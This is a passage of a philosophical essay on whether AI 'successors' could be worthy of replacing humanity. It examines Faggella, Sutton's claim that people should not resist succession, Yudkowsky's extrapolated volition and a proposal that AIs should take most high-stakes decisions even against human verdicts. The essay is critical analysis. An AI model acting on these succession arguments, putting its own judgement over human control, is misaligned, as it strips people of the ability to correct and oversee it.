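2. They reach these goods because their powers are greater than the crab's.
3. An artificial mind could exceed human powers by as much as human powers exceed the crab's.
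4. So it would probably reach goods that humans can't have or imagine.

This is quite a good argument that such goods are possible. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped enlarging the brain at exactly the size needed to appreciate everything worth appreciating. Humans are usually said to have "full" moral status, which similarly implies that no being could have a higher status. Schwitzgebel questions this way of talking in *Superhuman Moral Standing*.

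Faggella needs more than a possibility, though. He needs the goods on the higher rungs to be better than the ones below, which requires someone to rank them. In Daniel Quinn's novel *Ishmael*, a jellyfish tells an anthropologist how the world came to be. Its account starts with microorganisms in a chemical broth, moves through slimes, algae and polyps, and ends proudly with the appearance of jellyfish. *Excerpt from Ishmael by Daniel Quinn…* takes this as a warning that humans may also be partway up a much longer ladder. That is a fair reading, but the story raises an equal problem for people who expect higher rungs. The jellyfish gets the events right but wrongly assumes that the history of life was heading in its own direction. Someone who extends the human ladder upwards still assumes that life was heading in ours.

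If a horseshoe crab could rank animals, it might well rank them by endurance and put humans near the bottom. Its relatives have existed for more than 400 million years and have survived several mass extinctions with much the same body. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has already built weapons that could wipe it out. Ranking by endurance is defensible, especially if powers are supposed to matter because they help life persist.

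John Stuart Mill proposed ranking pleasures by asking people who have experienced both kinds. He thought that people who have known intellectual and bodily pleasures prefer a life that includes the intellectual ones, and that if a pig disagrees, it is because the pig knows only its own side. But no human has lived as a horseshoe crab, so people who compare its life with their own also know only one side.

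A defender can make a stronger case by ranking powers instead of pleasures. Humans have visited the sea floor and the moon, and they built sonar and armour when they lacked them. Any creature able to count options would probably admit that humans have more of them than crabs do, so this ranking may hold even when the judge isn't human. But it doesn't settle which life is better, because a crab could accept that humans can do more and still see no reason to want to be one.

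The futurist John Smart offers a ranking of intelligence that humans don't have to devise. Faggella, in *Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence*, summarises Smart's view that intelligence moves through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology, then to nervous systems and finally to digital minds, with a large jump in speed, agency and the capacity to model the world at each major transition. Smart may be right about the order, but unless there is some way to bridge the is-ought gap, coming later doesn't make a stage better. In many human lives, for example, dementia comes after wisdom without being an improvement on it.

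### Goods that nobody here could recognise

Even if higher goods exist, it isn't obvious that people can have a reason to promote goods they would never recognise. People can have reason to promote goods they won't enjoy themselves. Parents who can't read have an excellent reason to send their daughter to school, and a man born deaf can have a good reason to pay for a concert hall. But they can see what reading or music does for people whose joys and judgment they otherwise share, and they can ask those people about it.

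Humans might one day stand in this relation to an artificial mind. If they had checked its judgment for decades on matters they understood, and it told them about a good they couldn't experience, they would have some reason to believe it. A good that no human would accept as good, however the machine explained it, is a harder case. People would have only the machine's testimony to rely on, and the machine would have an interest in the outcome.

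Conitzer explores the difficulty through imaginary memoirs of humans devoted to ants. In the first, a man building a bridge for his colony hears a cry, runs to it with his spear and helps kill an anteater, caring more about the kill than about his own safety. Conitzer asks what would count, from the ants' perspective, as successfully aligning humans with ants, and finds no completely satisfactory answer. Those humans were at least trying to serve the ants, whereas Faggella's successor would pursue goods that have nothing to do with its makers, who would therefore have even less basis for judging it.

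Humans can suffer in ways that a crab presumably can't, such as from remorse or years of dread about a diagnosis. If a greater mind could have unimaginable goods, then by the same reasoning it could also be capable of unimaginable evils, and the two might look alike to a human observer. Faggella can reply that a more powerful mind would be better at avoiding whatever is bad for it. That is probably true of a single mind with full control of itself, but it is less reassuring about a whole civilisation, since humans have used their powers to develop anaesthetics and also to keep billions of animals in cages.

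Faggella's promise of unimaginable bliss appeals to people because they have felt something like bliss. If the higher goods resemble human ones, people have a reason to want them, but part of the standard then comes from human experience. To free the standard of human content, people would have to endorse goods without knowing what they are.

*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts Faggella's outlook with a "humanity forever" view. On that view, a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what people now care about, even after much moral reflection and even if nothing in it would offend them. The view need not be as rigid as "forever" suggests. Someone can welcome goods that nobody has thought of yet and still want each generation to be able to see why the next one values them. Over enough generations, the values might change beyond recognition without anyone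 having to accept a good on trust.

### A better forest

Rudolf Laine thinks that the promise of "more" fails even for something as simple as a forest. In his parable, a "Forest Successionist" tells a man walking among trees that plastic plants and drones could give him far more greenness and birdsong. The man says he prefers real plants. Asked why, he mentions that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have insects living in them. The successionist answers that advanced nanotechnology could give plastic plants more of all those properties, and that refusing would be a moral atrocity because it would deprive future generations of "infinitely plantier plants".

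The successionist treats the man's hurried list as a full account of what he loves. But people can rarely give a full account even of a forest, and Laine doubts that anybody could define love or happiness so well that a machine could increase the listed properties at the expense of the others without losing anything. The man could also resist the offer even if his list were complete. A widow would probably turn down a stranger who had all her husband's good qualities and was a little funnier, because she loved her husband himself and someone else with his qualities could not replace him.

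Laine also tests Faggella's view on the case of love. In an essay on AI companions, Faggella recommends "muses", virtual lovers that use a man's wish to earn a woman's love to make him work harder. Laine complains that this leaves out love for another person. A defender of potentia could reply that love helps life in many ways besides productivity. But he would still be valuing love for what it helps people do, and most people in love would find that an odd account of why it matters.

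Some of Laine's readers took the successionist's side about forests. One pointed out that most American forests are what loggers left behind. Less than 1% of the original forest on the East Coast survives, and an imported fungus has all but wiped out the American chestnut. Someone attached to his local wood may therefore be attached to the result of an earlier, bad replacement. The reader then described a superforest with trees as tall as redwoods, where worms and slugs would live in soil that collects on branches 200 feet up. The trees would grow their own handholds, and some would bear peaches. Glowing mushrooms would light the paths at night. The bears and wolves would never attack people, and there would be no mosquitoes.

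The superforest is a good answer to anyone who thinks that no forest could improve on the existing ones, and the reader sensibly wanted to keep some ordinary forests for variety. But it is designed for people. It has handholds for human hands, and a forest designed for mosquitoes would be different. The superforest appeals to people because they can see at once what is good about it, so it doesn't help Faggella, whose highest goods are meant to lie beyond human recognition.

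The same reader imagined a person fifty years from now who finds a particular AI compassionate and poetic and would rather have it as a descendant than a biological child. Such a person needn't be maximising anything. This picture of succession is gentler and more believable than most, and it works because the AI has qualities that people already love in one another.

Another reader objected to Laine's charge that potentia is a new word for a quantity with a trivial maximum. He interpreted potentia, without attributing this view to Faggella, as an open-ended process rather than a quantity, one in which life becomes more complex while respecting the individuality of humans. On this view, the first question is what sort of process should shape the future, perhaps a democratic or decentralised one, rather than whether humans or AIs are in charge.

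This avoids the trivial maximum, because an open-ended process has no final state to maximise. But open-endedness alone is a weak reason to value a process. A tumour also evolves new powers as it spreads, and those powers help it persist until it kills the patient. The reader's version is attractive largely because of its condition about human individuality, which doesn't follow from the idea of growing powers. Faggella can't easily adopt that condition, because he is prepared for humanity to be replaced.

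### Whatever wins

A tougher-minded successionist could drop all such conditions, let the process run and call whatever prevails worthy. Of all the proposals so far, this has the least human content. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, comes closer to it than most. He won the Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which machines learn by trial and reward.

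In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton divides the history of the universe into four ages. Dust gave rise to stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Now, he says, replicators are giving rise to designed beings, which their makers can understand and deliberately change. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and recommends meeting it with courage and pride.

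He gave Patel a four-part argument that succession, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view on how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

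The first premise is true, but rival governments have still agreed on particular bans, such as the one on chemicals that destroy ozone, so it doesn't prove that nobody could delay or shape the rest. The last is the most doubtful. Intelligence has helped humans as a species, but the cleverest people don't usually run anything. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* describes hypothetical "Ants 2.0", which have the bodies of ants and roughly the intelligence of pigeons but no inclination to dig nests, lay scent trails or look after their brood. If they replaced all the ordinary ants, ants would soon die out. A superintelligence could presumably work out that it needed the equivalent of a nest, so the example doesn't refute Sutton, but it does show that a higher place on the ladder doesn't guarantee a better chance of surviving.

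Sutton also thinks people should accept the outcome. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that when a journalist asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, he answered that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He added that people are the most interesting part of the universe now but might not always be, and that their end would be acceptable if they were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be.

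This answer is more moderate than it first sounds, because "interesting" and "best" don't mean winning, and a dull winner would fail Sutton's test. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a lecture in which he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. If he thought only winning mattered, he would have no reason to object to people who succeeded in enslaving them. He also compares AIs to children, whom no decent parent would want to fit with an off switch.

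So Sutton probably doesn't hold the pure view, but anyone who does can answer Sigal Samuel's question in Vox by saying that a winner needn't be valuable to anybody. The standard also isn't modeled on any particular human trait, and its defenders never have to revise it when people dislike the result, because human dislike doesn't affect who won.

For the same reason, they can't call any winner unworthy. Suppose one machine spreads across the galaxy by curing diseases and keeping its promises, and in another history a different machine spreads just as far by torturing everyone who gets in its way. The two are equally worthy by this standard. *The nature and significance of the conatus*, an article on the law and philosophy website Critical Legal Thinking, finds a similar result in one reading of Spinoza. On that reading, life is a struggle against annihilation and each thing has as much right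 as it can actually exercise, so might makes right. The article objects that Spinoza also describes another kind of striving, in which people try above all to change the body they had in infancy into one capable of a great many things, with a mind very conscious of itself and the world. This ideal of development is closer to what Faggella wants, but a creature could fall short of it and still win.

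The pure view also gives no guidance until the contest is over. If humans fight back against their successors and win, then humans were the worthy ones, so the view gives them no reason not to resist. Someone also has to decide when the contest ends. If it were judged today by how long each kind has lasted, horseshoe crabs would rank well above humans, and bacteria would rank above both.

Survival makes more sense as one requirement among several. According to Faggella, Robin Hanson warns in *A Successor Must be Adaptive* that humanity is losing the capacities that once made civilisations robust, and that a more adaptive successor is likely to replace the present world order. Someone can agree that a successor must be able to survive and still ask what it would do with its time.

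An essay on competition among future AIs takes the role of survival just as seriously but doesn't treat it as a measure of worth. It estimates a probability of at least 30% that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. Even an advanced mind that competes as hard as any other now, planning to use its gains for its real values later, would be at a disadvantage. It must make sure that every successor it designs shares those values, which is slow and takes many resources. A mind that is content for almost any successor to have power can skip the checks and expand faster. Empires faced a similar choice about colonies, which often broke away but sometimes still spread the parent country's influence.

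The writer calls beings "autopoietic", from the Greek for self-making, if their actions can be expected to increase the number and influence of beings like themselves. The beings most effective at this will control the future, more or less by definition. But the outcome isn't necessarily fixed, because several arrangements could be stable, and living things still carry traits from ancestors that competed hundreds of millions of years ago. The writer therefore suggests trying to start with good successors, such as accurate emulations of human brains, or AIs similar enough to mammals' brains to keep what matters about them.

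The writer openly judges value "from our perspective", and estimates that a future under unknown winners, who might be rather like an alien species, would have about 10% of the value of one in which humans stay in control. That is better than a future of paperclips, and the purpose of designing good successors is to raise the figure. If winning were enough to make a successor worthy, every winner would already score 100% and there would be nothing to raise.

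## Moral growth as a criterion

Anyone who writes down a standard for the future may get it wrong, and a successor powerful enough to enforce that standard could make the mistake permanent. A committee of philosophers in ancient Athens would probably have asked for an heir with courage and wisdom, and many members would have seen nothing wrong with one that kept slaves. Some writers therefore think a successor is worthy if it can recognise moral mistakes, including those it inherited from its makers, and change its values accordingly. They prefer this criterion to a fixed list of good things.

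Humans would then choose only the successor's initial values. If a thousand years of reflection removed everything merely human from those values, their human origin would hardly matter.

### Handing decisions to minds that can change

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that humanity should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, as long as these AIs take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their priorities as a result. In a footnote, Bentham's Bulldog prefers Faggella's worthy successor to the "Eternal Hominid Kingdom". But the proposal doesn't require humans to die out. AIs could gain power gradually through political rights, much as each human generation takes over from the one before. People could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with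 the rest of the universe.

Part of the argument applies to AIs in general. Engineers can deliberately build a compassionate mind, whereas evolution shaped minds without regard to virtue. AIs may also become much cleverer than people and quick enough to handle crises that unfold faster than people can think.

The argument for *reflective* AIs rests on humanity's moral record. Nearly every past society fought unnecessary wars or oppressed people for irrelevant reasons, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid such large errors. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that we neglect the suffering of wild animals and will neglect digital minds, which may one day vastly outnumber us. Good advice from AIs might not be enough, because people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change what they eat. They would presumably be even more likely to ignore an AI that recommended something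 stranger.

Locking in the wrong values could also make the future much worse. Totalists think the welfare value of a population depends only on its total welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra happy life is an improvement only if it is happy enough. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the critical-level theorist's ideal future might have about 1% of the value it could have had by totalist standards, and that the totalist's ideal might be actively bad by critical-level standards. Philosophers who have spent their careers on the question still disagree. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, similarly argued in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that we don't know enough about the best possible future to aim directly for it.

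Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to pass several tests before they take over. There should be strong evidence that they aren't scheming, and they should have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. They should be very intelligent and good at philosophy. They should also be willing to keep revising their values, but have stable preferences that change only for good reasons. Governments might require AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan. An early handover should include a legal way for humans to take back control.

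This criterion isn't meant to benefit humans. Bentham's Bulldog expects most of the beneficiaries to be digital and the AIs' most radical recommendations to be especially unpopular with people. When the criterion conflicts with human verdicts, the criterion is supposed to take precedence.

But the tests still rely on human judgement. One suggested test is to ask professional philosophers whether the AIs do philosophy better than the best humans. That may be the best test available, but an AI would fail it if every human philosopher thought its insights were nonsense, even if the AI was right.

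### Starting from humans on purpose

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on the same problem two decades earlier, and his proposal starts from humanity by design. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that the first superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

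In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says he wants to because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he felt less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

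Yudkowsky is impatient with people who would give an AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so an AI given only ten might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. He expects that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also notes that Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus until recently, and expects later generations to be just as shocked by something that seems harmless now, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages.

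Yudkowsky is cautious about how far to take this. Suppose our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The harder it would be to explain a future preference to people now, the less it should be used to make them do things, though it can still be used to warn them against something they would regret.

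Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version, based on what most *currently existing humans* would want under these conditions. Chimpanzees get no vote at the start, although the extrapolated humans might decide to give them one. The proposal therefore starts with humans by design, but its content could end up far from present human concerns.

Bentham's Bulldog goes further and would have the AIs pursue whatever is objectively good, if anything is. If nothing is, they should follow a compromise among the moral views people would reach on reflection. For example, if half of humanity would become totalists, totalism would get half the seats in an imaginary parliament of theories. That fallback is close to Yudkowsky's proposal, so the two plans differ mainly if moral realism is true.

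### Growth and drift

A mind can change by becoming kinder or crueller, and calling only the first change growth requires a standard. At the time of the handover, only humans can supply one. The charge of anthropocentrism therefore applies to moral growth as much as to any fixed list, though it is harder to notice.

Yudkowsky makes a very similar argument. When a reader, Samantha Atkins, suggested that a rare individual might have a better vision than the majority, he asked how the AI could know what was "better" or "wiser" except by consulting her own judgement of wisdom. She can ask how she would define wisdom if she knew more, and then let that better-informed self revise the definition again. She couldn't do this with a made-up word like "flongy", because she can't work out what she would mean by it if she were flongier. Yudkowsky compares the process to climbing a mountain from the foothills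 of her present self, with nothing reaching down from the summit to lift her.

A defender of the criterion can reply by defining growth by its cause instead of its result. Growth would be change that happens because a mind has met new evidence or a good argument. This would exclude drift, in which the values that spread most efficiently last, whether or not anybody has a good reason to hold them. Bentham's Bulldog expects drift unless there is an effort to prevent it. The definition of growth doesn't mention humans or kindness, so a non-human civilisation could use it.

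It is an improvement, and it handles Fred's diamond easily. But a mind can learn from an argument that its beliefs conflict without learning which one to give up. Many people believe that adding happy lives to the world doesn't make it worse, and that sharing welfare equally is an improvement if the total also rises. With some further assumptions, these beliefs lead to the *repugnant conclusion*, which is that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with wonderful lives. Most people also believe that this conclusion is false.

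Suppose two AIs notice the conflict. One accepts the conclusion and fills the galaxy with barely tolerable lives. The other decides that adding happy lives can make the world worse after all, and keeps its population small. Both made their beliefs consistent in response to the same argument, yet each thinks the other has made a terrible mistake. They chose differently because they started with different degrees of confidence in the conflicting beliefs, probably as a result of their training.

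Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people have reason to do now what they would want to do on reflection. If a man would refuse a drink once he learned it was poisoned, he already has a reason to refuse it. But the man, like Fred with his diamond, wants the same thing throughout and only learns how to get it. It is less clear what he should do if enough reflection would lead him to care no more about his own children than about strangers, and he might reasonably take that as a reason to be wary of reflection.

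Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that extrapolates a six-month-old baby's wishes without looking at anything outside the baby's mind. The result might be a kind of super-infant that never becomes an adult, because the baby doesn't plan to grow up and only its genes and parents direct it toward adulthood. Adults are confident that growing up is growth, but they have already grown up when they make that judgment.

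### Arguments that move only some minds

Even a very clever mind may not find the right direction from every starting point, because whether an argument compels a mind depends partly on how the mind works. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), Yudkowsky rejects the hope that an AI without constraints would arrive at virtue by itself. He imagines a mind in which a transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a little grey man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and switches the output to −3 volts. The second mind rejects the argument, however good it is.

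The same is true of ordinary reasoning about evidence. If someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next ball is red at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Another mind could start with different assumptions about the barrel, follow the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7. Yudkowsky thinks that removing every assumption wouldn't help either, because it would leave a rock and not an ideal philosopher of pure reason.

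Yudkowsky's argument refutes the idea that intelligence guarantees good values, but it doesn't show that there are no moral truths. The grey man could also block a proof that 7 is prime, and the proof would still be valid. People choosing a successor also don't have to persuade every possible mind, since they can decline to build one with a saboteur inside it. Yudkowsky's best illustration of his argument is an imagined species that believes intelligence does guarantee good values.

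The people in his story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) care only about making correct heaps of pebbles. They can't say what makes a heap correct, though they are sure about small ones such as 23 and 29. A leader called Biko declared that a heap of 91 was correct. Over the centuries educated people came to doubt this, and eventually they scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's original. Later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

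The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, which rules out 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103). The pebble-sorters haven't noticed this, but they do make progress. They correct old errors, and arguments can change their minds even when they have gone to war over the answer. Since richer and better-educated societies have always made better heaps, the pebble-sorters assume that a superintelligent AI would too, and they hurry to build one without worrying about what goals it will have.

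An AI could quickly discover that the pebble-sorters prefer heaps with a prime number of pebbles. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that if its makers had successfully told it to make correct heaps, it would never make a heap of 8. But understanding what the pebble-sorters value wouldn't make the AI value it too, and an AI with some other goal would have no more reason to sort pebbles than we have.

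The story counts against the view that moral progress is enough to escape a species' point of view. Prime numbers have nothing to do with the pebble-sorters' bodies or history, and any civilisation could identify them. But the belief that primes matter more than food or love is peculiar to the pebble-sorters, and thousands of years of genuine progress have only made them better at acting on it.

### A monster who reflects

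The philosopher Sharon Street would not expect reflection to make everyone moral. She is a constructivist about reasons, as *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* explains, and she accepts that there could be an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing people for fun above everything else. He knows all the facts, including exactly how his victims feel, and has no conflicting values. On Street's view, he has conclusive reasons to torture people.

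If this Caligula reflected for a thousand years, he might find that he had sometimes spared people out of laziness, and resolve to stop. By his own standards, that would be moral growth. Street can call him a monster and has every reason, from her own standpoint, to stop him, but she can't say he has reasoned badly. She thinks humans share many reasons because they share a nature, and that this nature could have been different.

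Real tyrants are probably less coherent than this. They tend to also want love or admiration, and many justify their cruelty with false claims, so reflection might well improve them. But engineers could build a mind with fewer mixed feelings than any human has, so a coherently cruel mind is a more practical worry with AI than with people.

Kantian philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard think Street concedes too much. On their view, anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to a moral law, so even a perfectly informed Caligula contradicts himself. If they are right, a machine could find the same law without relying on human nature, and moral growth would have the same direction for any agent. This would avoid anthropocentrism without requiring realism. But Caligula can value his own choices because they are his, and it isn't obvious why consistency then requires him to value anyone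 else's.

Street has also claimed that one conclusion, constructivism itself, holds from every possible point of view. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that this claim is inconsistent with her view that reasons for belief also depend on the believer's standpoint. If so, she can't assume that every reflective successor would conclude that its values are valid only for creatures like itself.

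Caligula would also have a reason to stop reflecting if he thought it might make him kinder, since his present values count kindness as bad. Even a much nicer mind could have a similar reason. An environmentalist who cares about forests, and not about whatever turns out to be best, might refuse to hear an argument that could change her mind. To keep growing, a successor would have to care about getting morality right, whatever that turns out to involve. That attitude isn't especially human, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people have little of it.

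### Two minds on a scale

A simple model shows what must be true for reflection to remove the effects of a human starting point. Suppose a mind's values can be represented by a number from 0 to 10, with two stable points, 0 and 10, where a mind finds nothing more to correct. Each step of reflection moves a mind halfway to the nearer stable point. One mind starts at 4 and another at 6. The last two columns show what happens if 10 is the only stable point.

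| Step | First mind, stable points at 0 and 10 | Second mind, stable points at 0 and 10 | First mind, stable point at 10 only | Second mind, stable point at 10 only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.25 | 9.5 |

With two stable points, each mind halves the distance to its own stable point at every step, so it improves by its own standards. But the gap between the minds grows from 2 to 9. One ends up near 0 and the other near 10, and each sees the other as having moved steadily away from the truth.

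If humans start at 6, their successor ends up at 10. If evolution had put humans at 4, the successor would have ended up at 0 and been equally satisfied. The successor therefore still depends on the human starting point, but only loosely. Every mind that starts above 5 ends up at 10, so a human at 6 and an octopus at 8 would eventually agree, and most details of human nature would not affect the outcome.

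With a single stable point, the gap halves at every step, from 2 to 0.25 after three steps, and the starting point stops mattering. A successor that began with human values would end up with the same values as one that knew nothing of humans. The first successor's values would still have a human origin, but their content would no longer follow a human model.

Such agreement would be remarkable, but it wouldn't prove that the minds had found the truth. If the single stable point were at 3, they would agree just as completely on 3. They agree because the same rule moves them all, and the model gives no reason to think that the rule leads to the truth. Similarly, all the clocks in a school may agree because they follow a master clock that is ten minutes slow.

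This limits what people could learn if AIs from rival companies all endorsed the same plan. Bentham's Bulldog proposes requiring such agreement mainly to stop one company from promoting its own narrow values, and it might work well for that. But if the AIs have learned from much the same human writing, their agreement is weak evidence that they have moved beyond human values.

Disagreement wouldn't prove that there is no truth either, since one mind might have found it while the other was stuck. Nobody knows how many stable points real reflection has, though some writers expect advanced civilisations to converge. Yudkowsky allows for several and isn't bothered, as long as people end up somewhere good to live. That attitude is sensible for someone who openly starts from humanity, but not for someone who claims to have found a cosmic standard.

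### What reflection can discover

A realist will object that reflection can do more than develop the values it starts from. It can also discover truths, as it does in mathematics. People probably count in tens because they have ten fingers, and they may have started counting to keep track of sheep. But reflection on numbers led them to results they had not invented, such as that there is no largest prime. The number we write as "1,957" in base ten is divisible by 19 in any notation. If ethics is like this, a successor could begin with human values and discover moral facts that do not depend on humans.

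This is a good reply to the claim that a human starting point must produce a human result. Realists can add that people have sometimes reasoned their way to conclusions that went against their own interests. Some slave owners, for example, freed their slaves because they came to believe that slavery was wrong.

The Heap Relativists, the cynics among the pebble-sorters, answer such examples by saying that opinions about heaps have wandered at random and seem to progress only because people in each age condemn whatever differs from their own views. They are wrong about heaps, because an outsider who knows about primes can predict which heaps later generations will reject. Moral history has no comparable formula. The best candidate may be that people extend moral concern to more and more beings, which fits the abolition of slavery and suggests that digital minds could be next. But this pattern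 has exceptions, since in many societies the dead and the gods have lost claims that people once took very seriously.

Ethics also lacks the checks that make mathematics trustworthy. Anyone who doubts that 1,957 is divisible by 19 can lay out 1,957 pebbles in 19 equal rows. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that moral answers don't seem verifiable in this way, but thinks there is a decent chance that AIs will eventually solve every difficult ethical question. On this view, once people were sure that an AI was good at philosophy, they would ask it whether a conclusion is objectively true or merely appeals to it. Trust in its answer would then depend on how they had judged its philosophical ability, and they have only human standards for that.

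A moral fact, unlike a mathematical one, would also have to give people a reason to care about it. Calculating 19 × 103 ended a war only because both sides already cared about correct heaps. Bentham's Bulldog says that a true moral claim, by definition, describes something people should care about. That definition explains what a moral truth would be like, but it can't show that any exist, just as defining "the largest prime" doesn't show that there is one.

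### Morality as part of a form of life

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, holds that morality is rooted in a form of life, the shared needs and activities that give moral words their meaning. People are helpless as children and depend on one another as adults, and they all die. Much of what they mean by loyalty, courage or forgiveness makes sense in light of these facts. If Vallor is right, a machine that has never needed anyone may be unable to grow morally, even if it becomes more consistent.

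The octopus shows why this is plausible. Most octopuses live alone, and a mother usually dies at about the time her eggs hatch. If octopuses developed a morality, it would probably include little about honouring one's parents, and more reflection wouldn't necessarily correct that.

But people can enter a form of life they weren't born into, as immigrants do when they learn a new country's customs and then argue about how to improve them. An AI that had worked alongside people for generations, made promises to them and relied on theirs might share enough of their life to take part in moral argument. Its moral growth would then be real by Vallor's standard, but it would be part of the growth of a human tradition that the AI had joined.

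A realist can accept much of this as an account of how minds learn morality, because people also learned arithmetic through activities such as trade. Vallor's view has stronger consequences if moral truths don't exist apart from such activities. A successor that outgrew every human form of life would then have left morality behind, perhaps for another practice it valued more, rather than purified human morality of its local features. People would have no common standard by which to call the change growth.

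## The point of view of the universe as a ground for criteria

If a successor outgrew every human form of life, people could still judge it fairly from a standpoint they could share with it. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher at Cambridge, looked for something like this in *Methods of Ethics* (1874). He wanted moral axioms that were clear and certain, and he thought a philosopher should tell people what they ought to think, even if they already thought otherwise. One of his axioms is that, from the point of view of the universe, the good of any one individual matters no more than the good of any other, unless helping one of them is likely to do more good.

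Sidgwick added "(if I may say so)" after "point of view", so he presumably meant the phrase figuratively. It describes how someone would judge if she set aside which individual she was. Suppose a nurse has one dose of a drug and two patients, one of whom is her brother. By Sidgwick's axiom, she should ask only which patient the drug would help more.

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar attempt in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Nagel says people become more objective by stepping back from their view of the world and forming a new one that includes them and their earlier view. A person can do this with her wants as well as her beliefs, and ask which of them still seem to give anybody a reason to act. Nagel thinks pain passes this test, because it seems no less dreadful when she ignores that it is hers. An ambition to climb Kilimanjaro doesn't pass, because it gives the climber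 a reason to train but doesn't give strangers a reason to help him.

Any creature that can think of itself as one among many could in principle reason in these ways. Neither standpoint mentions humans, and Sidgwick's seems to favour successionism. If artificial minds would get far more good out of a galaxy than people would, his axiom implies that they should have it. Human losses would count in full, but humans being our own species would matter no more than one patient being the nurse's brother. Sutton takes a similarly cosmic view when he says that humanity's end would be acceptable if people were holding the universe back.

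### What equal weight leaves open

To use the axiom, a judge has to know how much each individual counts and also what is good for each of them. On the usual reading, the value of a future is a sum:

V = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Here *g* is how well things go for an individual, and *w* is the weight the judge gives that individual. Impartiality sets every *w* to 1 but leaves open how to work out *g*.

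Suppose the envoy and her hosts, the blindminds, must choose who will settle an empty planet. The blindminds feel nothing and care above all about never losing a record. The candidates are a thousand cheerful beings who forget everything after a week and a thousand beings who feel nothing and forget nothing. The envoy measures good by pleasure, so she gives each cheerful being 10 and each unfeeling being 0, for totals of 10,000 and 0. Her hosts measure good by records kept, so their totals are 0 and 10,000. Both sides give every individual a weight of 1 and neither favours itself, but they rank the two populations in opposite order.

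Impartiality doesn't even settle whose good counts. The philosophers Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, who defend Sidgwick, once wrote that his axiom requires concern for all sentient beings. *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (Singer and de Lazari-Radek, 2016) corrects this. The axiom requires concern for any being that can have a good at all. If only the free actions of moral agents had value in themselves, the axiom would not cover mice or newborn babies. Sidgwick included every sentient being because he also held a separate belief, that pleasure is the only ultimate good.

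The axiom rules out criteria that give humans extra weight for being human, but it doesn't supply a criterion. To get one, an impartial judge also needs a theory of the good that other minds have reason to accept. The argument from introspection is meant to provide that theory by showing that pleasure is good and pain bad wherever they occur. But an argument about where human values come from challenges both this theory and the axiom.

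### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Sharon Street, the constructivist who imagined the coherent Caligula, thinks evolution makes moral realism very hard to believe. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. If there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, selection either pushed people towards them or had no relation to them.
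3. If it had no relation to them, human values could match these truths only by an amazing coincidence, and most of them are probably wrong.
4. If selection pushed people towards the truths, it must have done so because grasping them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.
5. But there is a better scientific explanation of why our ancestors' values helped them.
6. So realists must either accept that people know very little about value or accept bad science.

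As evidence for the first step, Street lists judgements that people in most cultures make: that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. She contrasts these with their opposites, such as the belief that someone's kindness is a reason to hurt him. Such beliefs are possible, but hardly anybody holds them, and creatures that did would have left few descendants.

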